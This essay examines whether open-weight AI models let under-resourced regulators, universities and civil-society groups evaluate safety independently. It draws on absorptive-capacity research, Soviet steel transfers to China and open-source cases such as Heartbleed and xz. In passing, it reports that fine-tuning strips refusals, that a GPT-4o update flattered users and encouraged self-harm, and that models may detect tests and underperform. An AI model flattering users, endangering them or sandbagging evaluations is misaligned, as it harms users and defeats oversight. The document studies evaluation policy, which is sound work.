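# Do open-weight AI models let low-capacity institutions evaluate safety independently?

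## The claim that open weights let outsiders check a model's safety

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights (its trained numerical parameters) anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model's weights stay with the developer, and outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service. People who favour publishing weights give several reasons, such as cheaper innovation and less power in the hands of a few firms. They also argue that it improves safety, because anyone can then check the model, and more checking should leave fewer dangers unnoticed. This is plausible for a well-funded laboratory, but less obvious for a telecommunications regulator with two data scientists or a digital rights group that owns no server. People who make this argument nevertheless count such bodies among the new checkers.

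The question matters more now because of who makes and uses the strongest open-weight models. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable ones are Chinese, and urges the United States to compete. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. The model scores 55 on a general index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, where the median for comparable models is 27 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), puts open-weight models three to twelve months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability.

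These models are widely used. According to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens (the short pieces into which a model splits text) in one November week on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many developers' models. People's Daily is a state newspaper and has an interest in promoting Chinese models, but Hugging Face (2026), the American platform where most developers post their weights, also credits them with 41% of a year's downloads. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, citing a Stanford analysis, reports that Singapore's national AI programme relies on Alibaba's Qwen models and that Huawei distributes DeepSeek's across Africa. People also build on the models they download. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counted over 100,000 derivatives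 of Qwen on Hugging Face.

Universities have also adopted open-weight models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for language models that researchers had used in their work. Among 2026 papers that relied on a single family of models, 44.0% used an open-weight one, and Chinese families made up 60.5% of that use. Dunivin warns against reading this as a turn to open science, since price, performance and language coverage also drive the choice. Nor is adoption evidence of safety testing. Download and usage counts measure only how far a model has spread, and a bank or ministry can use a model that nobody in the country has tested.

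### What a download contains

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is. The weights are the numbers in that calculation. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, first so that the model predicts its training text well and later so that it answers helpfully and refuses certain requests. Someone who has the weights and a description of the calculation can run the model without the developer's help.

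Outsiders cannot tell from the weights how a model was trained. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) observes that developers often call a model open when they have shared only its weights. They usually withhold the training data and the training code. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer releases no code, data or computing power. Some developers release more than the weights. Moonshot, for example, published a technical report with Kimi K3 and some of the infrastructure behind its training.

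A model's safety is harder to check without its training data. A model that does well on a public test may have the ability the test is meant to measure, or the questions may have been in its training text. Kapoor and colleagues cite this problem, called contamination, as a reason why even the basic validity of an evaluation depends on knowing something about the data. Tracing a bias to its source also requires comparing the model with its training data.

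The developer's own safety results are often missing too. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) read the documentation of ten widely downloaded language model families from 2025. Six of the ten mentioned screening the training data for safety, some in no more than three sentences. Only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, included tests of how the model behaves after someone deliberately alters its weights. Casper and colleagues add that developers may have done safety work they did not report. But outsiders cannot build on unpublished results, so they have to start from the beginning.

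### How the evaluator's position differs

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do, or tends to do, something harmful. It is independent when the developer does not control the questions, the methods, or the decision to publish. Independence is always somewhat fragile with a closed model, because every test passes through the developer's service. The developer can see the tests, change the model partway through, or retire it. Kapoor and colleagues write that regular retirements have undermined attempts to reproduce research, and that safety filters around a closed model can make some studies impossible.

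An open-weight model removes these obstacles. Nobody can take back a downloaded copy, and by default the developer does not see how people use it. Legal obstacles may remain. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers do not consistently protect good-faith safety researchers, and that some even prohibit testing their safeguards in their terms.

The permanence of released weights helps evaluators but also makes a bad finding harder to act on. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main closed models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month and which OpenAI could not have withdrawn from people who had already downloaded it.

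Open-weight models also require more testing than closed ones. A closed model reaches the public as one product, with its filters in place. Anyone running an open-weight model can switch the filters off and fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its weights and behaviour. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. Casper and colleagues estimate that the best known defences withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training, and they note that thousands of text models with deliberately disabled safeguards are already in circulation. Good behaviour in the original download is therefore weak evidence of how the versions people encounter will behave. To find the worst behaviour, an evaluator has to modify the model before testing it, which takes much more work than asking it questions.

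### The argument and its premises

The safety argument for open release is the claim that publishing weights makes AI safer because more outsiders can find and report problems. Its defenders usually put it in a sentence or two. Written out, it needs five premises:

1. The weights are available.
2. Outsiders can therefore test the model.
3. Enough of them do.
4. They find problems that matter.
5. Someone acts on the findings.

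Kapoor and colleagues made an early, careful version of this claim, writing that widely available weights "enable external researchers, auditors, and journalists to investigate and scrutinize foundation models". They had reason to expect this scrutiny to find problems. In earlier digital technologies, people from the groups most exposed to harm had noticed problems that developers missed, and developers often employ few people from those groups. But they claimed only that weights make evaluations of risk possible, adding that "they do not guarantee such transparency will manifest". They also listed expertise and the price of computing power as barriers that may remain after a release.

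Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make the current, bolder version of the claim in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They write for Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, and for Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models and so has a stake in the answer. Under the heading of a broader evaluator pool, they state that open release "directly extends oversight over frontier models to civil society, regulators, downstream developers". The word "directly" implies that available weights are enough for working oversight. Much later in the document, they concede that the benefit is not automatic and depends on people having "the skills and coordination to act on findings".

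They argue that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the danger of misuse at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors. If that barrier stops a poorly equipped criminal, it presumably also stops a poorly equipped regulator, but they don't account for this in their list of benefits.

The last premise is that someone acts, but public scrutiny of an open-weight model mostly begins after release, when the developer can no longer recall it. A developer can partly address this by giving selected outsiders earlier access, as Z.AI did for vetted security partners before it published the weights of GLM-5.3. But the developer then chooses the checkers, much as it would with a closed model. After release, a developer can still publish a corrected version, though Tse and colleagues point out that the correction works only where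 downstream users install it.

An essay from Brookings, an American research institute, questions whether the argument holds for African countries at all. Its definition of open access includes hosted services and staged releases, and some of its criticisms apply more to those than to downloadable weights. Sienka Dounia, an African safety researcher interviewed for the essay, met scepticism when he asked developers for access to models. Researchers don't need to ask for weights that are already public, but developers still decide whether to publish the next set.

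The essay's other complaint, that computing power and funding are scarce, applies fully to open weights. It cites a study of data scientists on Zindi, an African data science network, in which only 1% had a graphics processor (the kind of chip that runs AI models) on their own premises. Another 4% paid for one through a cloud service, mostly on budgets that bought about two hours a day on an ageing chip. The remaining 95% used ordinary laptops or free online tools with tight limits. The essay adds that funding for AI in Africa goes mainly to projects in health, farming and education, so even people who can test a model for dangers may find nobody to pay them to do it. The figures describe individuals, and a ministry or university could have better computing resources than its average data scientist. Still, they give reason to doubt that open weights lead to testing, let alone enough of it.

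### Five levels of evaluation

Whether an outsider "can test" a model depends heavily on what the test involves. Five levels cover most of the range.

1. Rerunning public tests through hosted access. The evaluator takes a published set of questions, sends it over the internet to a model on someone else's computers, pays by the token and scores the answers. Counting how many harmful requests a model refuses is a typical case.
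2. Writing new tests for a local language, law or use. A labour ministry might check whether a chatbot gives the correct notice period for a dismissal when a worker asks in Wolof.
3. Running a fixed copy on hardware one controls. The evaluator downloads one version of the weights, runs it on a machine it owns or rents, and chooses the settings. The model then stays the same from one test to the next, and confidential questions do not pass to the developer.
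4. Elicitation and fine-tuning to find worst-case behaviour. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, so that a test does not underrate it; better instructions, repeated attempts and extra tools all help. Fine-tuning goes further and changes the weights, for example to train away refusals before measuring a dangerous skill.
5. Studying the model's internals. The evaluator records the numbers that pass through the model as it works, and tries to establish what information it is using and how.

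Levels 1 and 2 are black-box testing, in which the evaluator supplies inputs and reads outputs. Level 5 and the part of level 4 that alters the weights are white-box testing, which also uses the weights or the model's internal activity. In an agent evaluation, the model uses tools to carry out a task with many steps, such as breaking into a practice computer network. Agent evaluations can take place at several of these levels and add work at each.

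A small team can rerun public tests and write local ones without the weights, by paying for tokens from a closed model. But any company may host an open-weight model, so the team can buy access from a firm other than the developer, and the developer then can't easily watch the tests or cut them off. The team has to trust the host, which may serve a compressed copy to save money. Casper and colleagues list compression among the changes that can impair a model's safety.

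Running a fixed copy of a model requires its weights. Studying its internals does too, unless a developer grants special access. Level 4 only partly requires them. Elicitation through instructions and tools works on any model that answers questions, and some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, on terms and within limits they set. But only someone with the weights can try the whole range of alterations that an attacker might try. For open-weight models, level 4 also matters most for extreme risks, because testing through inputs and outputs alone shows, as Tse and colleagues put it, only a lower bound on the worst behaviour. An institution that cannot fine-tune can download and test a version that somebody else has already stripped of its refusals, if it is willing to trust that person's work.

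The case for looking inside a model has grown stronger as models have become better at detecting tests. Bengio and colleagues now treat this as a practical problem for evaluators, because a model that detects a test may perform below its ability, and evaluators cannot tell this from its answers alone.

The distinctive benefit of open weights is therefore at levels 3 to 5, which also require the most from the evaluator. How much they require depends partly on the model's size. A student can run a fixed copy of some small open-weight models on a personal device at home, while the largest models need specialised machines.

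The levels are not numbered in order of usefulness. The Brookings essay notes that most testing of multilingual models happens in English and suggests that African evaluators could specialise in the languages and situations that others neglect. This is level 2 work, and a better-equipped laboratory abroad might never think of the question about dismissal in Wolof.

### What makes an institution low-capacity

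A low-capacity institution is one that has a reason to check AI models but too little of at least one of four resources: skills, compute, money or a mandate. Skills are the staff's ability to design a test, run it and tell a real finding from an artefact. Compute is access to suitable chips, whether owned or rented. Money pays for staff time, hosted access and machines, and the funding has to last because developers keep releasing new models. A mandate is the legal authority or recognised standing to question a developer, publish an unwelcome result and get a response.

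Different institutions lack different things. A national communications regulator may have the power to fine a company or suspend a service, but no employee who has ever run a model. A university group may have two excellent doctoral students and a single shared machine. It can publish what it likes, but companies don't have to answer its letters, and it will lose the students when they graduate. A civil society organisation that works with migrant workers may know exactly which wrong answers would hurt them, but depend on a volunteer for programming and on yearly grants meant for something other than AI. Any of the three could manage level 2 with modest help, but for level 4 on a frontier model, all three may fall back on reliance, which means basing their decisions on an assessment by a better-resourced body.

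Rich countries have such institutions too. A municipal consumer office in Germany or a small college in the American Midwest can lack the same resources, though it can usually borrow a machine or hire a consultant more easily. Capacity also depends on the task. Casper and colleagues mention that platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify and remove models that break their content rules because there are so many to examine.

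## Absorptive capacity: the theory and the studies of technology transfer

An institution that has a model's weights but few skilled staff could in principle learn on the job by trying things out, reading what other evaluators have published and improving from one test to the next. Economists and management scholars have long studied how well organisations learn from outside sources, mostly in manufacturing firms. Their main concept is absorptive capacity, which Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects.

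### Why learning depends on prior knowledge

Cohen and Levinthal's argument starts with individuals. People remember new material by linking it to concepts they already have, so a person with few relevant concepts retains less and can do less with it. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP. Brief exposure does not build this background. Cohen and Levinthal cite the psychologist Harry Harlow, who suggested that practice on one type of problem helps little with the next if the learner stops before mastering the first. Similarly, a beginner testing an AI model may report that it failed every question without first checking, as an experienced evaluator would, whether the scoring program misread the answers.

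An organisation's absorptive capacity also depends on how knowledge moves between its members. One specialist, known as a gatekeeper, can follow outside developments and explain them to colleagues, but the colleagues need enough background to understand the explanation. A regulator that hires a single machine-learning graduate may therefore gain less than it expects, because the lawyers who decide on enforcement can't judge what the graduate tells them. Cohen and Levinthal also count knowing who knows what, inside the organisation and outside it, as useful knowledge. This is easier to acquire, and even a small institution can build up a good list of people to call.

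An institution can also try to buy capacity by recruiting experts or paying consultants. Cohen and Levinthal thought this works only up to a point, because much of the expertise a firm needs concerns its own products, routines and problems, which people learn by working there. But they had product development in mind. A one-off test of a chatbot depends less on an institution's internal routines, so a consultant could probably do more of it.

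An organisation that already has some absorptive capacity can acquire more at lower cost and is better at judging which new developments deserve attention. Cohen and Levinthal call the extreme case lockout: a firm stops investing in a fast-moving field and loses the ability to notice signs that the field has become important. It then sees no reason to invest again, and if it eventually does, the same capacity costs more than it would have earlier. They note the irony that "the firm needs to have some absorptive capacity already to value it appropriately". A ministry in this position could go years without realising what it was missing. Cohen and Levinthal expect such organisations to look for new approaches only after something has gone wrong.

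Cohen and Levinthal's own statistical test of the theory was indirect. They reasoned that firms should spend more on their own research when outside knowledge is harder to absorb. Basic science is harder to absorb than applied science because universities do it without any particular firm's needs in mind. Across 1,719 business units of 318 American firms, research spending relative to sales was higher where basic science mattered more to an industry's technical progress, and slightly lower where applied science mattered more (the coefficients were 0.189 and −0.080 in one version of the analysis). Computer science is an applied field, but its effect resembled that of some basic sciences, and Cohen and Levinthal suggest that its rapid pace made it hard to keep up with. These results fit the theory, but the test measured only what firms spent and did not show whether the spending helped them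 learn.

Zahra and George (2002), in *Absorptive Capacity*, later divided the concept into potential and realised capacity. Zou, Ertug and George (2018), in *The capacity to innovate*, summarise potential capacity as acquiring and assimilating knowledge, and realised capacity as transforming and exploiting it. A team has potential capacity if it has downloaded a model, read its documentation and can explain how it works. It has realised capacity once it can produce a result that somebody uses. The two may need different kinds of support. Zou and colleagues report research in which job rotation and contact between departments mainly strengthened potential capacity, while close ties among staff mainly strengthened realised capacity. Counts of downloads or workshop attendance relate, at best, to potential capacity.

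### Access multiplied by skills, compute and mandate

Cohen and Levinthal's account of where a firm's technical knowledge comes from amounts to a short formula:

knowledge = own research + absorptive capacity × (competitors' leaked knowledge + knowledge from outside the industry)

The firm's own research produces knowledge directly and also raises its absorptive capacity. Outside knowledge contributes only in proportion to that capacity. In their words, "a firm is unable to assimilate externally available knowledge passively".

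The same idea gives a simple model of how much an institution can do with an open-weight AI model:

scrutiny = access × skills × compute × mandate

Scrutiny here means finding problems and getting somebody to deal with them. If it meant only finding them, the formula would not need mandate. Each factor runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means having everything a particular evaluation needs, so the same team can score 0.8 on skills for a test of local labour law and 0.05 for fine-tuning a frontier model. Money is not a separate factor because its effect comes through buying staff and computing power.

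Two invented institutions, a regulator and a laboratory, want to find a frontier model's worst-case behaviour. The regulator has strong legal powers but almost no technical staff. The laboratory has excellent staff and machines but less power to make a developer respond. In this example, access is 0.3 while the model is closed and rises to 0.9 when the developer publishes the weights. The table gives the product of the four factors and, for comparison, their average.

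| | Regulator | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Compute | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Mandate | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Product with closed model | 0.006 | 0.108 |
| Product with open weights | 0.018 | 0.324 |
| Average with closed model | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Average with open weights | 0.56 | 0.80 |

Under the product model, publishing the weights adds 0.216 to the laboratory's scrutiny and 0.012 to the regulator's, one-eighteenth as much. If the regulator had no skills, it would gain nothing. Training the regulator's staff would help more than publishing the weights. If training raised its skills from 0.05 to 0.5 while the model stayed closed, its scrutiny would reach 0.06, more than three times the level it would reach with open weights alone. With both changes, it would reach 0.18.

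The average is an additive model, so the amount each factor contributes doesn't depend on the others. Both institutions therefore gain 0.15 from open weights, and strength in one factor makes up for weakness in another. People who defend open release by counting every regulator and civil society group as a new checker seem to assume something like this.

An experiment could tell the two models apart by giving skilled and unskilled evaluators either limited access or full weights, and counting the problems that each of the four groups finds. The additive model predicts that full weights would help both kinds of evaluator find the same number of additional problems, while the product model predicts a much larger increase for the skilled ones. Comparing percentage increases instead of numbers would hide this difference, because both institutions in the table triple their scrutiny and would appear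 to have benefited equally.

In a stricter version, scrutiny equals the smallest of the four factors. The regulator's score is then 0.05 both before and after release, and extra access has no effect until the regulator improves its skills. Distinguishing this version from the product model would require data with several levels of skill.

### Soviet furnaces with and without Soviet training

A historical accident in China comes close to such an experiment. In the 1950s the Soviet Union helped China build large industrial complexes, known as the 156 Projects although the final number was 139. The governments planned for the plants to get Soviet machinery and training from Soviet experts, who would stay for about three years. Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, followed the programme's 304 steel plants for more than four decades.

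The programme ran late because Soviet factories could not make everything China had ordered, and fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed equipment. The experts also had to learn to operate machines that were new even in the Soviet Union, and then wait for translators who were still learning Chinese. Meanwhile, all 304 plants started up with old Chinese equipment. Relations between the two governments broke down, and in July 1960 the Soviet Union withdrew its experts and stopped deliveries. By then, 98 plants had received machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither.

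Three Chinese steel plants, in Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan, were each meant to get a copy of the same blast furnace works in Volgograd. A fire destroyed the furnace intended for Taiyuan. The other two furnaces arrived, but the Soviet experts trained the workers at Baotou and had to go home before they reached Tangshan. Gardner Clark, who studied the Chinese and Soviet steel industries for decades, visited in the early 1960s. At Baotou he saw systematic quality control and good steel. At Tangshan, workers were copying Soviet designs without thinking about them, and the plant scrapped enormous amounts of its output. Taiyuan was still running its old equipment.

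To measure such differences across all 304 plants, Giorcelli and Li estimated an equation of this form:

log output of plant i in year t = plant effect + year effect + β × machines + γ × training + error

The plant effect removes differences between plants that don't change over time, and the year effect removes anything that affected all plants equally in a given year. β measures the difference between plants that got machines and plants that got nothing, and γ measures the additional difference that training made. Both have a separate value for each year before and after the transfer, so they show how the effects developed.

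For the first two years, the plants with only machines produced no more than the plants with neither, probably because nobody there knew how to run the machines properly. Their advantage grew to 12.0% in the seventh year, then shrank, and was no longer statistically significant after 20 years. Plants that also got training produced 7.9% more than the machines-only plants after two years, 19.1% more within 20 years and 48.7% more after 40. Productivity, meaning output for given amounts of labour, capital and materials, followed much the same pattern.

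To improve daily operation, Soviet experts taught a sampling method that cut the time needed to determine the composition of hot metal from 50 minutes to two, so workers could correct a batch before it was finished. They also taught preventive maintenance, and unexpected stoppages fell. But the advantage kept growing long after the experts left, and Giorcelli and Li explain this by what the trained plants did next. These plants set up research laboratories and schools for technicians. By the late 1960s a newer technique, continuous casting, had made the Soviet equipment obsolete, and the trained plants were much more likely to adopt it. The machines-only plants adopted it no more often than plants that had received nothing.

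Across all the programme's industries, firms that had received only machines did no better in 1985 than firms that had received neither machines nor training. The trained firms produced 41.5% more value added than the machines-only firms. Suppliers and customers of the trained steel plants also became 19.2% more productive than those of the machines-only plants.

These comparisons are fair only if the three groups of steel plants would have developed alike without the transfers. Nobody can observe that directly, but Giorcelli and Li give good reasons to believe it. Accidents and slow language courses had little to do with a plant's prospects, and planners couldn't easily send a furnace or a team to a more promising site because each plant copied a specific Soviet one. Average output in the three groups differed by less than half a per cent in the year before the transfer, and there was no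 sign of diverging trends in the five years before it. The groups were similar in their distance from coal, planned equipment and political connections, and later upheavals such as the Great Leap Forward did not affect one group more than another.

The production data come from a command economy whose managers had reasons to exaggerate. Giorcelli and Li reply that the reports were for internal use, that customers could check deliveries, and that after the split the government would more likely have understated the value of Soviet help. They find the same pattern in separate archives on technology adoption. I find this fairly convincing for the direction of the results, but less convincing for their exact size.

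A more basic limit here is that no plant received training without machines, the group for which the product and additive models make different predictions. If Soviet training would have helped just as much in plants with old Chinese equipment, the additive model could fit the results too. Giorcelli and Li read the results as evidence that machines and training strengthen each other, and the account of the upgrades supports that reading. The results show more firmly that the benefit of the machines alone did not last.

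The plants were also isolated. Western countries kept up an embargo until at least 1978, so a plant whose experts had gone home had few other places to learn. An evaluator today can take a course, hire someone or write to a colleague abroad, so a lack of initial training should be less lasting than it was at Tangshan.

### What the studies of firms found

Most studies of absorptive capacity measure the capacity and results of many firms, then calculate the correlation between the two, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. A meta-analysis by Zou and colleagues pooled these correlations from 241 studies and found that the relationship depended heavily on how researchers had measured capacity.

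Some studies measure absorptive capacity from company records, usually as research spending relative to sales. In these studies, the average correlation with innovation was 0.135, or less than 2% of the variation between firms. In studies that followed the same firms over time, it was 0.041. Other studies ask managers to rate their firm's ability to find and use outside knowledge. In these studies, the correlation with innovation was 0.476, or about 23% of the variation, and the correlation with success in receiving knowledge from other firms was 0.394.

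The larger figures come from surveys, which measure absorptive capacity more directly, but they may be too high because a manager who thinks highly of the firm may rate both its capacity and its innovations generously. The survey studies also measured firms at only one point in time, so they can't show whether capacity or innovation came first. Zou and colleagues suggest that research spending misses several parts of absorptive capacity, and note that it correlates only 0.185 with the survey ratings in studies that used both. The true relationship probably lies between the two sets of figures. They also found signs that journals had favoured positive results for three of the ten relationships they checked, but correcting for this did not turn any strong relationship into a weak one.

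*In search of precision in absorptive capacity research* (Song, Gnyawali and colleagues, 2018) separates a firm's effort (its investment in building knowledge) from its existing knowledge and its procedures for spreading that knowledge internally. Effort is the measure researchers use most, but it had the weakest average effect of the three. A funder who wants more independent evaluation therefore has reason to be careful about counting grants or computing hours as capacity, because a university can receive both and still have nobody who knows how to design a test.

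A later meta-analysis, *Absorptive capacity in a more (or less) absorptive environment* (Stettler, Moosauer and colleagues, 2024), bears more directly on openness. It pooled 145 studies covering 434,985 firms. Absorptive capacity was associated with more innovation everywhere, but the association was stronger where intellectual property law protected knowledge less. It was also almost twice as strong in the smartphone era as before the internet or in its early days, when information was harder to get. Absorptive capacity therefore seems more valuable when knowledge is easier to reach, as the product model predicts.

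If publishing weights works like weaker protection, it should help evaluators who can already use them the most, and it may widen the gap between strong and weak evaluators even if everyone gains something. The comparison is loose, though. Countries with weaker protection differ from North America and Europe in many other ways, and the 1980s also differ from the 2010s in many other ways. Stettler and colleagues also found that the average effect was twice as large in low-tech manufacturing and services as in high-tech industries, and evaluating a frontier model is more like high-tech work.

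The studies of firms give less support to the idea of lockout. If capacity simply accumulated, older firms should have more of it. Zou and colleagues found a slight negative correlation with age (−0.040), and suggest that established firms become too rigid to respond to new ideas. *Meta-analytic research on absorptive capacity and entrepreneurial engagement* (2023), a doctoral thesis from the University of Amsterdam, found that absorptive capacity tended to be more strongly associated with managers' choices than with a firm's history. History still mattered, partly through its influence on the managers. This is encouraging for a regulator that has never tested a model, because although a late start makes the work harder, the evidence gives no reason to think that it rules out catching up.

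### Foreign investment and the schooling threshold

Economists have found a similar pattern in whole countries. When a foreign company builds a factory in a developing country, local people may learn from the technology it brings. Lee, De Gregorio and Borensztein (1994), in *How Does Foreign Direct Investment Affect Economic Growth*, used data on investment from industrial countries in 69 developing countries over two decades. Foreign investment contributed more to growth than domestic investment did, but only where the host country had a minimum stock of human capital. Wang and Wong, in *FDI, Education, and Economic Growth*, describe the threshold in the published version of the study as a level of secondary schooling, and argue that the quality of schooling matters as well as the quantity.

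Unlike the steel study, this kind of research tests directly for an interaction, by including a regression term that multiplies foreign investment by schooling. If the effects of investment and schooling were additive, the coefficient on that term would be zero. A positive coefficient means that investment has a larger effect where people have more schooling. If the effect is also negative or absent at low levels of schooling, there is a threshold.

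Bénétrix, Pallan and Panizza (2022), in *The Elusive Link Between FDI and Economic Growth*, repeated the analysis with newer data. For 1970 to 1989, they again found the positive interaction in a sample of 81 countries, although it was significant only at the loosest conventional level. For 1975 to 1994, the estimate was smaller and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In more recent periods, foreign investment was associated with faster growth in the average country, but this link was weaker where local conditions were better.

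They suggest that global supply chains may explain the change. From the 1990s, better communications let companies coordinate complicated work across borders, so a country could host one stage of production without the skills for the rest. That made it easier for a country to enter an industry. But the companies could keep the most valuable stages in countries with more skilled workers, and the host country then learned less from having the factory.

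Similarly, a ministry with few skills of its own might get a usable AI evaluation by sending its questions to a model on a foreign company's servers and running a foreign institute's ready-made tests. AI agents that can write and debug the test code might further reduce the skill needed. But the people able to design a new test, or to notice that an old one no longer worked, would still be outside the ministry. The later results therefore weaken the claim that an institution needs a fixed level of skill before access is useful. They don't show whether access builds the skills the institution will need next.

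### How far the comparison holds

A set of weights differs from a blast furnace in ways that favour the newcomer. A furnace could serve only one plant, and Taiyuan had no other when the fire destroyed its furnace. Weights can go to every institution at once, and copying them costs almost nothing. Much of the software and many of the instructions for testing models are also public. Cohen and Levinthal expected learning to be easier when outside knowledge is explicit, simple and aimed at the learner's needs. In the extreme case, where learning takes no special expertise, prior knowledge would make no difference. Rerunning a published test through hosted access comes fairly close to that case, but fine-tuning a model to find its worst behaviour takes special expertise.

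The evidence is less clear on whether public manuals can replace training. The Soviet deliveries included blueprints, and the machines-only plants still fell back. But the departing experts took their materials with them, so those plants may have lacked documents as well as teachers, and the study can't separate the two effects. The content of the training suggests that how well a manual can replace it varies by task. A manual could probably have conveyed the two-minute sampling method, but it is less likely to have enabled a plant to set up a research laboratory that could develop the next steelmaking process.

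Rapid change puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Soviet furnaces took about a decade to become obsolete, and AI developers replace their models much faster. Cohen and Levinthal expected organizations in faster-moving fields to need more staff just to keep up. Zou and colleagues found weak support for this in seven studies, where absorptive capacity contributed less to innovation when technology and customer demand changed quickly. A skill such as designing a fair comparison will stay useful over time, but evaluators may have to rewrite their scripts for each new model.

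A regulator also has different reasons to learn. Nearly all these studies concern firms, which lose customers when they fall behind. A regulator that misses a dangerous model may never find out, or may find out only after someone has been hurt, so it is under less pressure to invest than a firm is. Researchers have begun to use the concept beyond product development. Criadoperez et al. (2020) apply it to evidence-based management, the use of research findings in an organisation's decisions, which is closer to what a regulator does with a test report. They still rely on correlations from the existing literature on absorptive capacity.

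The biggest difference is that these studies measure how well organisations make things, while an evaluator only has to judge what others have made. The steel data suggest that judging may take less expertise. Chinese plants had the right to reject faulty steel from their suppliers, and Giorcelli and Li use those rejections as one measure of quality. These plants could tell that steel was bad without knowing how to run the furnace that produced it.

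## How inspection works in open-source software and medicines regulation

Like the customers of the Chinese steel plants, outsiders can inspect the product in open-source software and medicines regulation. Anyone can read the code of an open-source program, and any health ministry can buy a box of tablets and send it to a laboratory. Both fields have existed long enough for us to see who inspects the products and what they find.

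### Heartbleed and the many-eyes claim

Supporters of open-source software say that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people can look at a program, somebody will notice each mistake quickly. The safety argument for releasing model weights is much the same.

The best-known counterexample is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that a large share of websites used to encrypt their traffic. OpenSSL had a heartbeat feature for confirming that a connection still worked. One computer sent another a short message and stated its length, and the other sent the same message back. The code did not check that the stated length was correct, so an attacker could send a single word, claim it was tens of thousands of characters long, and receive the word plus whatever was next to it in the server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys.

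Robin Seggelmann, a German volunteer, had submitted the heartbeat code on New Year's Eve 2011. According to Digital Trends, the code passed review and its flaw stayed in public view for over two years before anyone reported it. The Register (2014) suggested that perhaps only Seggelmann and Stephen Henson, the developer who accepted the change, had ever studied it. OpenSSL had 429,699 lines of code and millions of users, but Seggelmann said very few of those users took part in the project.

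Estimates of how many people maintained OpenSSL differ, probably because they count volunteers differently. Scientific American's *Heartbleed Shows Government Must Lead on Internet Security* gives four people and a budget of less than $1 million a year. Digital Trends reports eleven, of whom only Henson worked on OpenSSL full time. Steve Marquess, who managed the project's money, wondered why bugs like Heartbleed had not happened more often.

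The Scientific American article explains the neglect as a public-goods problem. Everyone benefits from secure encryption software whether or not they pay for it, so each user waits for somebody else to pay. The article argues that a security audit costing another million or two dollars might well have prevented the flaw. eWeek's *Heartbleed a Year Later* cites its writer's rough guess, made in the first month, that fixing the flaw would cost more than $500 million in total.

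After Heartbleed, nineteen companies committed almost $4 million to a fund for critical open-source projects. OpenForum Europe credits the fund with paying two full-time OpenSSL developers, and eWeek puts the amount raised at $5.5 million. OpenSSL's code was already public, and the remedy was to pay skilled people to work on it.

### One engineer and a slow login

The second case was deliberate. In early 2024, someone with permission to change xz, a file-compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system, hid a backdoor in it. On some systems, the backdoor could have let its author into servers through ssh, the program administrators use to log in remotely.

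Andres Freund, a database engineer, discovered the xz backdoor by accident. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) wrote that over several weeks he had noticed logins using too much processor time and errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. He traced both to xz. Part of the backdoor was only in the packaged release files, so a volunteer who had carefully read the project's public code would have missed that part.

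Many others helped once Freund had raised the alarm, according to a message he quotes in a later post. Delalande (2024), replying on the same mailing list, hoped that recent Linux kernel changes involving the backdoor's suspected author would now get extra scrutiny. Openness mattered too, because Freund could trace a slow login to the source code. With a closed program, he might only have been able to complain to the vendor. But the discovery also depended on luck, and on one person who knew how much work a login should take and was bothered when it took more. Nobody knows how many similar backdoors have gone unnoticed.

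### How long flaws survive in public code

Larger studies suggest that Heartbleed's two years were not unusual. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, estimated in *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) that a flaw typically goes undetected for about four years. That estimate is probably too high, because security notices often say only that a flaw affects every version up to a certain one. In those cases GitHub counted from the earliest version, even if a programmer had introduced the flaw much later.

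*Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) used a finer method on Android, Google's phone operating system, tracing faulty lines of code back through the project's history to see when they first appeared. For 549 patched flaws, the average lifetime was between 883 and 1,350 days, or about 2.4 to 3.7 years. Both studies could include only flaws that had been found, and leaving out those still hidden makes the averages too short.

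Fixing a flaw usually takes less time than finding it. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) reports a median of 34 days to create a patch for known flaws across many open-source projects. However, *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) found that maintainers are taking longer to resolve reported flaws, despite potentially higher community engagement. A project with more participants does not necessarily have more people repairing flaws. None of these figures shows that closed software does better, since flaws in closed code also go unnoticed and outsiders have fewer ways to find out.

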